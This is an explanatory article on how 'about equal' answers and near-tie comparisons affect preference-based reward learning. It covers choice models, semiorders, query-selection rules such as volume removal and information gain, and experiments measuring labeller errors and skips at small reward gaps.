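# "About equal" answers in preference elicitation: how hard comparisons affect reward learning

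## How machines learn from comparisons, and what a tie can mean

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine on people's judgements about which behaviour is better. Each question, called a preference query, shows a person two or more options, such as robot movements or chatbot replies, and asks which is better. From many such choices, a program estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. The program then searches for behaviour that scores well under that rule. Some queries show options so alike that the person has no good answer. The effect on the learned reward then depends on how the person responds and how the program uses the response.

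Engineers use comparisons because the alternatives are often worse. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls writing a reward function by hand extremely challenging for complex tasks. Engineers can instead infer the reward from people's demonstrations of the task, but people are often poor demonstrators. Steering a robot arm with many joints by remote control is hard, and the result may look little like what the person wanted. Judging two finished movements is easier. But a comparison reveals only one choice, while a demonstration reveals one at every moment of the movement. Each comparison therefore carries little information, and it matters if a question is wasted.

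### The learning loop

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that picks up plates from the kitchen table. Its program starts with no information about how fast the owner would like it to move, so it assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot shows the owner two reaches for a plate, one at 4.9 m/s and one at 5.1 m/s, and the owner has to say which is better.

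Each reach is a trajectory: the full sequence of states (where the arm and the plates are) and actions (what the motors do) from start to finish. When whole trajectories take too long to watch, researchers often show a segment, a short stretch cut out of one. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, such as its average speed or its smallest distance from a glass. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

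R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The weights represent the owner's taste, so learning the reward means finding the weights. The choice of features limits which tastes the reward can express. If speed is the only feature, a linear reward can express "faster is better" or "slower is better", but not a preference for a middle speed. To allow for that, the designer has to add a second feature, such as the square of the speed.

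The program starts from a probability distribution over the possible weights. It shows a query, records the answer, and updates the distribution with Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each set of weights proportional to the old probability times the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The program repeats this until the questions run out or are no longer worth asking. Then a planner looks for the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, or a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. In two of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues showed participants trajectories optimised for the learned rewards and asked which one suited them better.

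Training a language model follows much the same process on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling answers and scoring them with the reward model. Here the options are written answers to the same prompt, and the policy is the language model itself. The reward model is a neural network that takes the prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, so nobody has to pick features by hand.

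### From a reward gap to a probability

Bayes' rule needs to know how likely each answer is under each candidate reward. A formula that supplies this is a choice model, and the standard one is logistic, also called the Bradley-Terry model. It depends only on the reward gap, the difference in reward between the two options:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Bıyık and colleagues describe the person in this formula as noisily rational: better options win more often, though not always. To put numbers on it, suppose the owner's ideal speed is 8 m/s and the reward drops by one unit for every metre per second away from that ideal. (This is an invented scale, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

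| Query | Reward gap | Chance of picking the second speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 against 5.0 m/s | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4.9 against 5.1 m/s | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 4 against 6 m/s | 2 | 0.88 |

On the kitchen query, this owner picks the higher-reward option only slightly more often than chance, even though they firmly prefer fast movements. The query is a near-tie, meaning the rewards of its two options are too close for the owner to choose reliably.

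The same numbers determine how much the program learns. Suppose it has narrowed the owner's ideal to 8 or 2 m/s, each equally likely. If the owner picks 6 over 4, the probability of 8 rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the owner picks 5.1 over 4.9, it rises only to 0.55. Ten picks of 5.1 in a row would provide as much evidence as the single pick of 6, but an owner whose ideal is 8 picks 5.1 only about 55 times in 100. The 45 opposite answers cancel 45 of those picks, so it takes about 100 questions to build up a surplus of ten.

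A program that ignores human error would rate 4.9 against 5.1 as an excellent question, because if answers were always right, either answer would rule out half of the range from 0 to 10. Some methods for picking pairs make this mistake.

Two further properties of the logistic model matter for ties. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the model's predictions, because only the gaps between rewards enter the formula. The size of a gap can't be interpreted without knowing how noisy the person's choices are, because doubling all the rewards describes someone with the same tastes who makes fewer mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues note that one can add a separate temperature parameter, which multiplies the rewards, to capture how noisy a given user's choices are.

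For language models, the formula becomes a training loss. Lambert gives it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice. When the model scores two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. When it scores one answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 if the label matches the model's ranking and 2.13 if it doesn't, so training strongly corrects the model when it confidently disagrees with the label. The formula requires one chosen answer and one rejected answer, so it has no way to represent a judgment that neither is better.

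### Four states of mind behind one answer

Say the owner has watched the two reaches and would like to answer "about equal". There are at least four quite different reasons why.

A tie here most likely means that the person cannot see a difference. The two movements take about 204 and 196 milliseconds over a reach of one metre, and a person standing at the kitchen table will not notice a difference of eight milliseconds.

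They might also see a difference and not care about it. Someone comparing 4 m/s with 6 m/s on an empty table may notice straight away that one is faster, yet have no preference between them.

A person might also answer "about equal" because they are torn. Suppose the faster reach also passes closer to a wine glass. The owner likes the speed and dislikes the risk, and cannot say which matters more. This is not quite the same as finding the two options equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to either one, such as a centimetre more clearance, should settle the question. But someone who doesn't know how to weigh speed against breakage may well still be unable to choose.

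Finally, the person may not have looked closely. They might glance away during the thirtieth query of a session and answer "about equal" because it seems acceptable.

The linear reward shows why the distinction matters. With two features, the reward gap is

(weight on speed × difference in speed) + (weight on clearance × difference in clearance)

If an owner can't see any difference, the differences are tiny and the answer puts almost no constraint on the weights. The owner might still care a great deal about speed. An owner who sees a difference in speed but doesn't care about it has reported that the weight on speed is close to zero. For a torn owner, both terms may be large, with opposite signs. If they cancel, the tie is very informative because it fixes the rate at which this person trades speed for clearance, while an ordinary preference would only put a limit on that rate. If the owner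 wasn't looking, the gap could be any size.

A single button sends the same signal in all of these cases, so the program cannot distinguish them from the answer alone. It can compute from the features that the two speeds differ by only 0.2 m/s and guess that the owner noticed no difference. But that guess may be wrong if the feature list is incomplete. If the reaches also differed in how the elbow swung, and no feature measures the elbow, the program will attribute the answer to speed even though speed had nothing to do with it.

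A second question helps somewhat to explain a tie. In their user studies, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants after each query whether they could tell the difference between the options, and separately how easy the choice had been. People who answer "no" either saw no difference or didn't look properly, but those who answer "yes" may still be either indifferent or torn.

### Just noticeable differences and semiorders

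The oldest theory covers the case where a person cannot see the difference. The nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner explained such failures by a threshold called the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person recognises as an increase. The threshold is statistical, because the same person may notice a given increase on one trial and miss it on the next.

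The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce brought the idea of just noticeable differences into the theory of preference. Utility theory, the economists' account of rational choice, generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. This assumption lets one sort all options into classes of equals, but it requires people to detect every difference in utility, however small, which they don't. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) set out axioms for preferences in which indifference need not be transitive, and showed that they amount to a utility theory with just noticeable differences.

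His example, which Suzuki (2010) retells in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, concerns someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the drinker is indifferent between every cup and the next, yet still prefers the first cup to the last.

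Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. For a finite set of options, as Suzuki reports, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that a preference relation is a semiorder exactly when one can give every option x a utility u(x) such that

the person prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

for some positive number δ. Here δ is the indifference threshold, the gap that an option must exceed before the person prefers it. Go back to the robot and imagine an owner who likes speed and notices differences above 0.3 m/s. They cannot choose between 4.9 and 5.1, or between 5.1 and 5.3, but they prefer 5.3 to 4.9.

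If a program trains on ties by recording "about equal" as "these two rewards are the same number", the first two answers imply that 4.9 and 5.3 have the same reward, which contradicts the third answer. In the coffee example, 400 such ties would imply that one cube tastes as good as five. Under the threshold reading, each tie means only that the gap between two rewards is no larger than δ, and 400 small gaps can add up to a large one.

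The semiorder fits some ties better than others. Anyone who prefers w to x and x to y has placed w and y more than two thresholds apart, so no fourth option can lie within one threshold of both. A torn owner can easily break this rule. They might prefer 8 m/s to 6 and 6 to 4, but be unable to weigh any of the three against a very slow reach that stays well clear of the glass. No assignment of utilities with a single threshold reproduces those answers. So δ reasonably describes people who can't see a difference, and can also cover people who see a small one and don't mind it, but a model with one threshold will misdescribe conflict between two features.

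In Luce's semiorder, a person has no preference between two options if the gap in value between them is below a threshold, and a certain preference if it is above. The logistic model has no threshold, so even a small gap shifts the odds slightly. Neither model describes people quite accurately, and some choice models combine a threshold with noise.

### Three ways a near-tie enters the data

How a near-tie gets recorded depends first of all on which buttons the designer has put on the screen.

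A forced choice has no "about equal" or skip option, so a person who can't tell which option is better has to guess. If the logistic model holds, about 45 in 100 guesses go to the worse option when the reward gap is 0.2, and every guess is recorded in the same form as a confident answer. Guesses from many people on the same pair can still reveal a small gap, because they split about 55 to 45. But a single label per pair gives no split, and people who guess by habit (always the left option, or always the last one they saw) don't produce the right split anyway.

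If the screen has an "about equal" button, the person can report that neither option is noticeably better. The program can use this third kind of label only if its choice model assigns it a probability. The plain logistic formula doesn't, so a designer has to extend the formula or throw the answer away.

In principle, a skip is a refusal to compare the options, while an "about equal" answer is a judgement about them. A skip usually gives no training label, so the query takes up the person's time without providing any information about the reward. An interface with both buttons might help separate the four states of mind a little, if indifferent people press "about equal" and torn people press skip. But unless the instructions are very clear about which button to use, some people will use them the other way round.

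## Why learners that seek uncertainty pick near-ties

A program that draws its pairs at random will show some near-ties by chance. Many programs instead choose their pairs, a practice engineers call active query selection, because human answers are expensive. As Bıyık points out, the answer to a two-option query carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. The usual approach is to ask the question whose answer the program can least predict. But an answer can be hard to predict because the program has too little information about the person's taste, or because the person can't choose. A selection rule that doesn't distinguish these cases will favor near-ties.

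### Volume removal

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues found this confusion in volume removal, then a popular selection rule. To score a query, the program draws a large sample of candidate weights from its current distribution. For each possible answer, it uses the choice model to compute the probability of that answer under each candidate, then averages these probabilities to get P̄(answer).

Now suppose the person gives the answer. Bayes' rule lowers the candidates' probabilities, and before the program rescales them to add up to 1 again, their total has shrunk from 1 to P̄(answer). The missing part, 1 − P̄(answer), is the "volume" that the answer has removed. Since the program doesn't know which answer it will get, it weights each one by its probability:

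expected volume removed = Σ P̄(answer) × (1 − P̄(answer)) = 1 − Σ P̄(answer)²

The rule picks the query with the highest value. The averages add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With K options, the value is therefore at most 1 − 1/K, which a query reaches whenever every answer is equally likely on average. For two options, this maximum is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 2 × P̄(A) × P̄(B), as Bıyık shows in an appendix to his thesis. The same appendix covers an older version of the rule, from *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), which maximises the volume removed under the less favourable answer. With two options, both versions pick the same queries.

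If the robot shows the same reach twice, every candidate picks each copy with probability 1/2, so both averages are 1/2 and the score is 0.5, the highest possible for any query. Theorem 1 of *Asking Easy Questions* is that a query whose options are all identical is a global solution of volume removal. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the candidates, but the formula averages first. The theorem holds either way.) The 2019 paper calls the identical query "the" global solution. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, changed this to "a" global solution, which is right because much better queries can reach the same score.

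The rule measures the volume removed before the program rescales the probabilities. An answer about two identical reaches halves every candidate's probability, which removes half the volume, so the rule gives the question the highest score. Rescaling then doubles every probability, so the distribution is the same as it was before the answer.

### Three questions with the same score

In the kitchen robot example, the owner's ideal speed is again narrowed to 8 or 2 m/s, and the reward scale is the same as before. The robot could ask these three questions.

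| Query | Chance of picking the second reach if the ideal is 8 | If the ideal is 2 | Average | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 m/s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4.45 against 5.55 m/s | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 bits |
| 2 against 8 m/s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

(The logistic formula gives 0.998 in the last row. Rounding it to certainty keeps the arithmetic simple.)

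A learner can resolve its uncertainty by asking "2 or 8?" but learns nothing by asking "5 or 5?". Volume removal can't distinguish these questions because it uses only the average column.

In practice, sampling tends to break the tie between them in favor of less useful questions. Say the program draws 100 candidates and, by chance, 52 have an ideal of 8 and 48 have an ideal of 2. The averages for "2 or 8?" are now 0.52 and 0.48, and its score falls to 0.4992. The kitchen query, 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, scores 0.49999. The identical pair still scores exactly 0.5, because it is perfectly balanced whichever candidates are drawn. An informative question is balanced only if it splits the candidates exactly in half, so ranking by score puts these three in reverse order of usefulness.

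Volume removal has nevertheless worked in experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best query, which usually gets stuck on one of the score's many local peaks before it finds the identical pair. The queries at those peaks may well be better questions. Still, *APReL* (2021), which introduces a software library for preference-based reward learning, notes that volume removal often presents very similar trajectories, and that Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer proposed an additional objective to counter this.

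### Information gain

The last column of the table comes from a different rule. Information gain is the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about the reward once it has the answer. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A 50/50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit, a 75/25 answer has 0.81 bits, and a certain answer has none.

One could compute the entropy of the distribution over weights before and after each possible answer, but there is an easier way. The information that an answer provides about the weights equals the information that the weights provide about the answer. The rule can therefore work entirely with answers, of which there are only two:

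information gain = H(answer, averaged over the candidates) − average of H(answer, for each candidate)

The quantity before the minus sign is the learner's uncertainty, meaning how poorly the program can predict the person's choice. The quantity after it is the person's uncertainty, meaning how unsure someone with the candidate's weights would be when choosing. A question scores high only when the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

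The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit in every row of the table. The person's uncertainty is 1 bit for the identical pair, 0.81 bits for the middle query and 0 for "2 or 8?". Subtracting it from the learner's gives gains of 0, 0.19 and 1 bit. The gain is about 0.007 bits for the kitchen query and 0.47 bits for 4 against 6 m/s, roughly 65 times as much.

The identical pair has zero information gain, the lowest possible value, so it moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Bıyık and colleagues didn't have to add a bonus for easy questions, because a person who is guessing already provides little information. The rule also takes little more computation, since both rules sum the same choice probabilities over the same sampled candidates.

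The comparison of information gain and volume removal used four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. Each task was run with 100 random sets of true weights, and a simulated teacher, a program that answers from a known reward, responded to the queries. The learner chose its queries from 500,000 randomly generated pairs. Success was measured by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. The learner improved faster with information gain in all four tasks. Information gain also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions, which suggests that volume removal selected harder questions than random choice would have.

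These simulated teachers erred according to the choice model the learner assumed, so the comparison shows how information gain performs when that model is correct. The paper's user study is a tougher test, and the real people in it also found the information gain questions easier.

The theory behind both rules is weaker than it first appeared. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so programs greedily choose the best next question and ignore later ones. Earlier work had shown that greedy volume removal comes close to the most volume that any sequence could remove. But the 2020 paper points out that this bound applies to volume before rescaling, so it guarantees little about learning. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain in 2019 but had dropped it by 2020, because the proof requires that a question's expected value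 never rise after the program receives other answers, and information gain doesn't have that property.

### Near-ties late in learning

Even a program that chooses questions by information gain will eventually ask about near-ties. Suppose the kitchen robot has narrowed the owner's ideal speed to 7.9 or 8.1 m/s, and it offers 6 against 10. An owner whose ideal is 7.9 prefers 6 by a reward gap of 0.2, and an owner whose ideal is 8.1 prefers 10 by the same amount. Either owner would pick the preferred speed only slightly more often than chance, so the gain is back to 0.007 bits. No other pair of speeds does better, because the two candidate rewards never differ by more than 0.2 at any speed.

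When the remaining candidates nearly agree about everything, any question that separates them has to be close, so near-ties late in learning don't always mean the selection rule is bad. This fits the simulations, where selecting questions by information gain reduced wrong answers mainly in the early queries.

Stopping is often the better choice at that point. Bıyık and colleagues score each query by its information gain minus a penalty, which can represent the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. Under their assumptions, the program should stop exactly when the best remaining query has a negative score. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per question, the kitchen robot should stop rather than ask about 6 and 10.

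The remaining uncertainty may also be unimportant. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) argues that volume removal and information gain are both meant to pin down the reward parameters, even though many different parameters can lead to behaviour that is the same in every respect the designer cares about. It proposes that the learner identify the reward only up to differences that show in the behaviour. For example, the difference between 7.9 and 8.1 m/s over a one-metre reach is about three milliseconds, which is too little to justify asking the owner to answer twenty near-ties.

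### Disagreement between reward models

When the reward is a neural network with many thousands of parameters, keeping a full probability distribution over them is difficult. Engineers often use an ensemble instead. They train several reward models on the same answers, from different random starting points, and treat the spread of the models' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement sampling then picks the pairs where the models disagree most about which option the person will prefer. PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm by Kimin Lee and colleagues that trains simulated robots from preferences, selects its queries this way.

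Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that this rule also favours near-ties. Their Proposition 1 assumes that each model in the ensemble estimates the true rewards of two segments, r₁ and r₂, with random errors, and that the logistic formula turns the difference between its estimates into a probability. The variance of that probability across the ensemble then rises as the gap between r₁ and r₂ shrinks.

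Learners that seek uncertainty pick near-ties because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Two models that estimate the reward gap as −1 and +1 predict probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If they estimate 3 and 5, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. The estimates are 2 apart in both cases, but in the second case the models agree about the choice. The proof approximates the curve to get a formula for the variance of the predicted probabilities. With errors whose standard deviation is 1, the formula gives 0.063 for a true gap of 0 and 0.011 for a gap of 4.

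This result rests on an assumption about noise. Mu and colleagues suppose that every estimate has the same spread, and that a model's error on one segment is independent of its error on the other. That is doubtful for segments that look alike. If a model overrates a reach at 4.9 m/s, it will almost certainly overrate a reach at 5.1 m/s as well, and when it subtracts one estimate from the other the errors largely cancel. The general formula, which Bıyık uses in his thesis for a different kind of reward model, includes this effect:

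variance of the estimated gap = variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance

For two identical segments, the covariance equals the variance, so the variance of the estimated gap between them is zero. Every model in the ensemble then predicts exactly 0.5, and there is no disagreement. For nearly identical segments, disagreement is almost as low. With a correlation of 0.99 between the errors and a true gap of 0, the variance of the predicted probability falls from about 0.063 to about 0.001. An ensemble therefore has some protection against choosing pairs of identical or nearly identical segments, which volume removal lacks.

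The spread can also vary from segment to segment. An ensemble that has seen many slow walks and no backflips will probably disagree more about a backflip, whose estimated reward might be far from that of a slow walk. Disagreement sampling could then select a backflip and a slow walk over two familiar walks with closer estimated rewards. The pull towards equal rewards described in Proposition 1 is real, but whether it determines which pairs are selected depends on how the errors differ across segments. It often did in Mu and colleagues' tests, where most of the selected pairs were too close for the simulated teacher to tell apart.

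### Equal reward and similar appearance

Mu and colleagues also conclude that disagreement sampling produces segments with similar and often indistinguishable behaviour. Proposition 1 doesn't establish this, because two movements can earn the same reward and look very different. For example, an owner whose ideal speed is 8 m/s values reaches at 6 and 10 m/s equally, though the second is two-thirds faster.

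The distinction matters even more when the program has only a single best estimate of the reward. In the example of the fast reach that passes close to a wine glass, the owner's taste might be one of two candidates. The first gives speed a weight of 2 and clearance a weight of 1, and the second reverses these weights. The robot asks the owner to choose between a reach that is 3 units faster and one with 3 units more clearance. An owner with the first taste prefers the fast reach by 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 3, and an owner with the second prefers the safe reach by 3. Either owner would pick their favourite about 95 times in 100, so the answer provides about 0.72 bits of information.

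Averaging the two candidates makes both weights 1.5, so the estimated reward gap is zero and the query looks like a tie. A program that uses only the averaged weights can't distinguish this good question from a useless one that compares two copies of the same reach. If it selects the smallest estimated gap, it may ask either question, and if it avoids small estimated gaps to spare the person trouble, it rejects the good question along with the useless one.

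An owner who weighs speed and clearance equally will still struggle to answer the wine glass question, but the program couldn't have predicted that.

### The utility balance debate

Market researchers debated this problem before roboticists did. In conjoint analysis, a survey method, people compare descriptions of products, such as a cheap laptop with a short battery life and an expensive one whose battery lasts all day. From their answers, the analyst estimates how much they value each feature. In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina (1996) recommended using earlier estimates of these values to write questions whose options are about equally attractive. They called this property utility balance and reported that it could reduce the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50 per cent.

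This looks like advice to ask near-ties, and in a sense it is. The logistic model shows why it can still be good advice. If p is the chance that the person picks the first option, the information that one answer provides about a feature's weight is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

The product p × (1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5, which is the argument for balance. But the difference in the feature is squared, and it is zero for identical options. A balanced question is valuable when the options differ a lot and their advantages offset each other, as with the two laptops. Huber and Zwerina treated balance as one of several design principles. Another was that the options in a question should share as few feature levels as possible.

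When the options differ in only one feature, no other feature can offset the difference. Moving the options further apart makes the difference larger but the choice more predictable. Information peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92 times in 100. A gap of 0.2 provides about 44 times less information. So the most useful question about speed alone is usually easy for people, and only questions about trade-offs can be both close and informative.

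John Hauser and Olivier Toubia (2005) were more critical of balanced questions in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. They studied surveys that choose each question based on the respondent's earlier answers and ask people to rate how strongly they prefer one option. Balancing the options biased the results by making features with small values come out too high relative to features with large ones. The survey picks its pairs using estimates that contain errors, and those errors then influence which answers it collects. They also found that balanced questions were more likely to be inefficient, and in one data set people's errors on them were at least as large as on questions fixed in advance. They judged the damage to be modest, about the size of ordinary response error.

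It's unclear how much of this applies to robots, because ratings of strength are a different kind of answer from choices, and the bias depends on how the analyst estimates the values. A program that applies Bayes' rule to every answer already accounts for the answers that led to each question, so adaptive selection shouldn't bias its estimates if its prior and choice model are correct. The criticism about inefficiency is harder to answer, because balanced options may not differ in anything that matters.

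### The choice model decides which questions look easy

Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty, which the program calculates from the choice model and never observes directly. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their method, and the kitchen query shows how much.

Suppose the program assumes that the owner is ten times as sensitive to reward as they really are. For 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, it multiplies the gap of 0.2 by 10 and predicts that the owner will pick the better option 88 times in 100. It therefore calculates an expected gain of 0.47 bits from the question, when the true figure is 0.007. It also updates too far on the answer. If the owner picks 5.1, the program raises the probability of an ideal of 8 from 0.50 to 0.88, when it should raise it only to 0.55.

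In the extreme case, the program assumes that people never make mistakes. The person's uncertainty is then zero for every pair with any reward gap, so information gain equals the learner's uncertainty. Assuming too little sensitivity is probably less harmful, at least in this example. The program would choose options further apart than necessary and learn too cautiously from the answers, but the owner could still answer correctly.

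Even when the overall noise level is right, the logistic formula can misstate how hard a comparison is, because it uses only the reward gap. A choice between options with very different rewards counts as easy in the model, even if the options differ in a dozen ways and the person has to weigh them all.

One partial remedy is to learn each person's noise level along with their preferences. Bıyık describes two versions in his thesis. The more exact version chooses questions purely for what they reveal about the reward, but it's much slower because it has to sample a new set of weights for every noise level it considers. The faster version treats the noise level as another unknown and tries to learn everything together, so it may use some of its questions to learn how erratic the person's choices are instead of what they prefer.

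## How often people err or decline when the options are close

The logistic model predicts that people make most of their mistakes when the reward gap is small. To test this on people, an experimenter has to know each pair's gap in advance. This is easy with simulated robots, because the simulator calculates a reward at every time step. The experimenter adds up the rewards in each clip, picks pairs whose totals differ by a set amount, and records which clip people choose.

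### Two experiments with known gaps

In their work on S-EPOA, a method that tries to select queries whose options people can tell apart, Mu and colleagues tested how well people judge close comparisons. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips (50 time steps) from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies, and picked the clip that better achieved the task. They judged 60 pairs at each reward gap and agreed with the simulator's reward less often as the gap shrank.

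The written instructions cover four tasks. A running cheetah should go as fast as possible, and if two speeds look similar, the labeller picks the cheetah that travelled further. A two-legged walker should be upright first, then fast. The other two tasks use a four-legged robot, which should stand first and then move at a walking or running pace, with body height as the final tie-breaker. The description mentions no skip option, so labellers apparently had to choose, with advice on how to break ties. The cheetah tie-breaker adds no information when the clips are equally long, because the cheetah that travels further also has the higher average speed. Distance may be easier to see than speed, but a labeller who can't see a difference in either has to guess.

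In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) could count refusals as well as errors because they let labellers skip unclear pairs. They measured query clarity, the share of queries on which people state a preference instead of skipping, and label accuracy, the share of those preferences that agree with the simulator. The tasks were dial-turn, in which a robot arm turns a dial; hammer, in which a robot arm drives in a nail; and walker-walk, in which a two-legged figure walks.

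The gaps vary greatly between tasks only because the rewards are on different scales. The reward is at most 10 per step in Metaworld, the collection the arm tasks come from, and at most 1 in the Control Suite. A 50-step clip can therefore total at most 500 in Metaworld and 50 in the Control Suite.

| Gap on dial-turn and hammer | Gap on walker-walk | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
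| 300 | 30 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |

Clarity and accuracy both rose with the gap. The rise in clarity is expected if labellers use the skip button sensibly. The rise in accuracy is more surprising, because labellers could have skipped every pair they were unsure about, yet some of the preferences they stated at small gaps still disagreed with the simulator. A skip button therefore doesn't filter out all the wrong labels, assuming the simulator's preferences are correct.

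The result also rules out the logistic formula applied to the simulator's unscaled rewards. At a gap of 10, that formula predicts a wrong choice about once in 22,000 queries, so accuracy on dial-turn would have been almost perfect at all three gaps, with no room to rise. A reward model trained on human labels avoids this problem because it learns its own scale. But a simulated teacher that uses the raw rewards would almost never err on these queries, unlike real people.

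### What 60 judgements can establish

In the *CLARIFY* experiment, labellers judged 20 queries for each gap across three random seeds, which presumably means 60 judgements per gap on each task. (A seed is a starting point for the program's random numbers, so three seeds don't mean three people.)

Suppose 42 of 60 labels (70 per cent) agree with the simulator. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then about 58 to 82 per cent. Accuracy at two gaps would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before one could be reasonably sure the difference wasn't chance. Sixty labels per gap are enough to detect a large fall in accuracy between a gap of 300 and a gap of 10, but not to show how accuracy changes between them.

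The accuracy estimate is less certain than the clarity estimate because it excludes skipped queries. If labellers skip 40 of the 60 closest pairs, only 20 labels remain, and the confidence interval around an accuracy of 70 per cent widens to about 20 points on either side. The accuracy estimate is therefore least certain at small gaps, the ones of interest here.

The choice of labellers limits these experiments more than the number of queries does. In both experiments, the labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and presumably knew what result to expect. Neither paper gives the number of labellers, and at least three researchers worked on both, so the second experiment isn't an independent check on the first. Ordinary users would probably make more mistakes on the same clips because they have had less practice.

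Mu and colleagues ran the *CLARIFY* experiment to justify a simulated teacher that skips every query whose gap falls below a fixed threshold. The results support the general idea that people decline more often when the gap is small. They give much less support to a sharp cut-off, because three widely spaced gaps are too few to distinguish a sudden jump in clarity from a gradual rise. These experiments are useful for the direction of the effect, but the error rates for simulating a typical user need to come from another source.

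### Errors against a simulator's score

"Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with the simulator, and a labeller can disagree with the simulator without making a mistake.

The *CLARIFY* instructions bring the labellers' criteria close to the simulator's reward. For dial-turn, labellers first compare how accurately the arm reaches the dial. If that is the same in both clips, they compare how well the gripper is closed, and if that is also the same, how close the arm is to its target position. The prompts name these as components of the task's reward, so the labellers knew what the simulator measured. Labellers asked only to choose the better clip might have judged something else, such as how smoothly the arm moved.

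But applying a ranked list of criteria can give a different answer from the reward function. For example, an invented score for walker-walk might give up to 10 points for standing and up to 10 for moving. One figure gets 9 for standing and 2 for moving, and another gets 8 for each. The instructions put standing first, so a labeller who notices the small difference in stability should pick the first figure. The second has the higher total, 16 points to 11, so the label counts as an error even though the labeller saw everything correctly and followed the instructions.

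Instructions of this kind can produce answers that no reward function fits. Suppose the labeller notices a 2-point difference in stability but not a 1-point difference.

| Figure | Stability | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 1 |

A and B look equally stable, so the labeller picks A because it is faster. They pick B over C for the same reason. But C is visibly more stable than A, so they pick C over A. These preferences form a cycle, which even Luce's semiorder doesn't allow. Each forced label follows the labeller's instructions, yet every possible reward contradicts at least one of the three.

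Some of the measured error may also come from labellers valuing something other than the simulator's reward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, model human preferences by regret, which is roughly how far a behaviour falls short of the best that was possible in the circumstances. One clip might show the walker starting on the floor and getting up skilfully, while another shows it starting at full speed and beginning to stumble. The stumbling walker may well collect more reward over 1.5 seconds, but a person judging how well each one is controlled could reasonably prefer the walker that gets up. This is an argument about how to model people, and it doesn't establish that the labellers in either experiment judged this way. If some did, their disagreement with the simulator could persist at large gaps, unlike a perceptual mistake.

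### Response time

Psychologists and economists have measured difficulty without a simulator, for example by timing how long people take to answer. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reviews this research and reports that when people value two options about equally, they choose less consistently and typically take longer to decide.

Drift-diffusion models explain why these go together. In such a model, a person accumulates evidence about two options as a noisy running total. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate proportional to the reward gap, and the person answers when it reaches one of two boundaries. With a small gap the drift is slow, so the total wanders for longer and noise is more likely to carry it to the wrong boundary. In the simplest version, where the total starts halfway between the boundaries, the chance of choosing the better option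 follows the logistic formula exactly. The average decision time, as a fraction of the time for an exact tie, is

relative time = tanh(gap / 2) / (gap / 2)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
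| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

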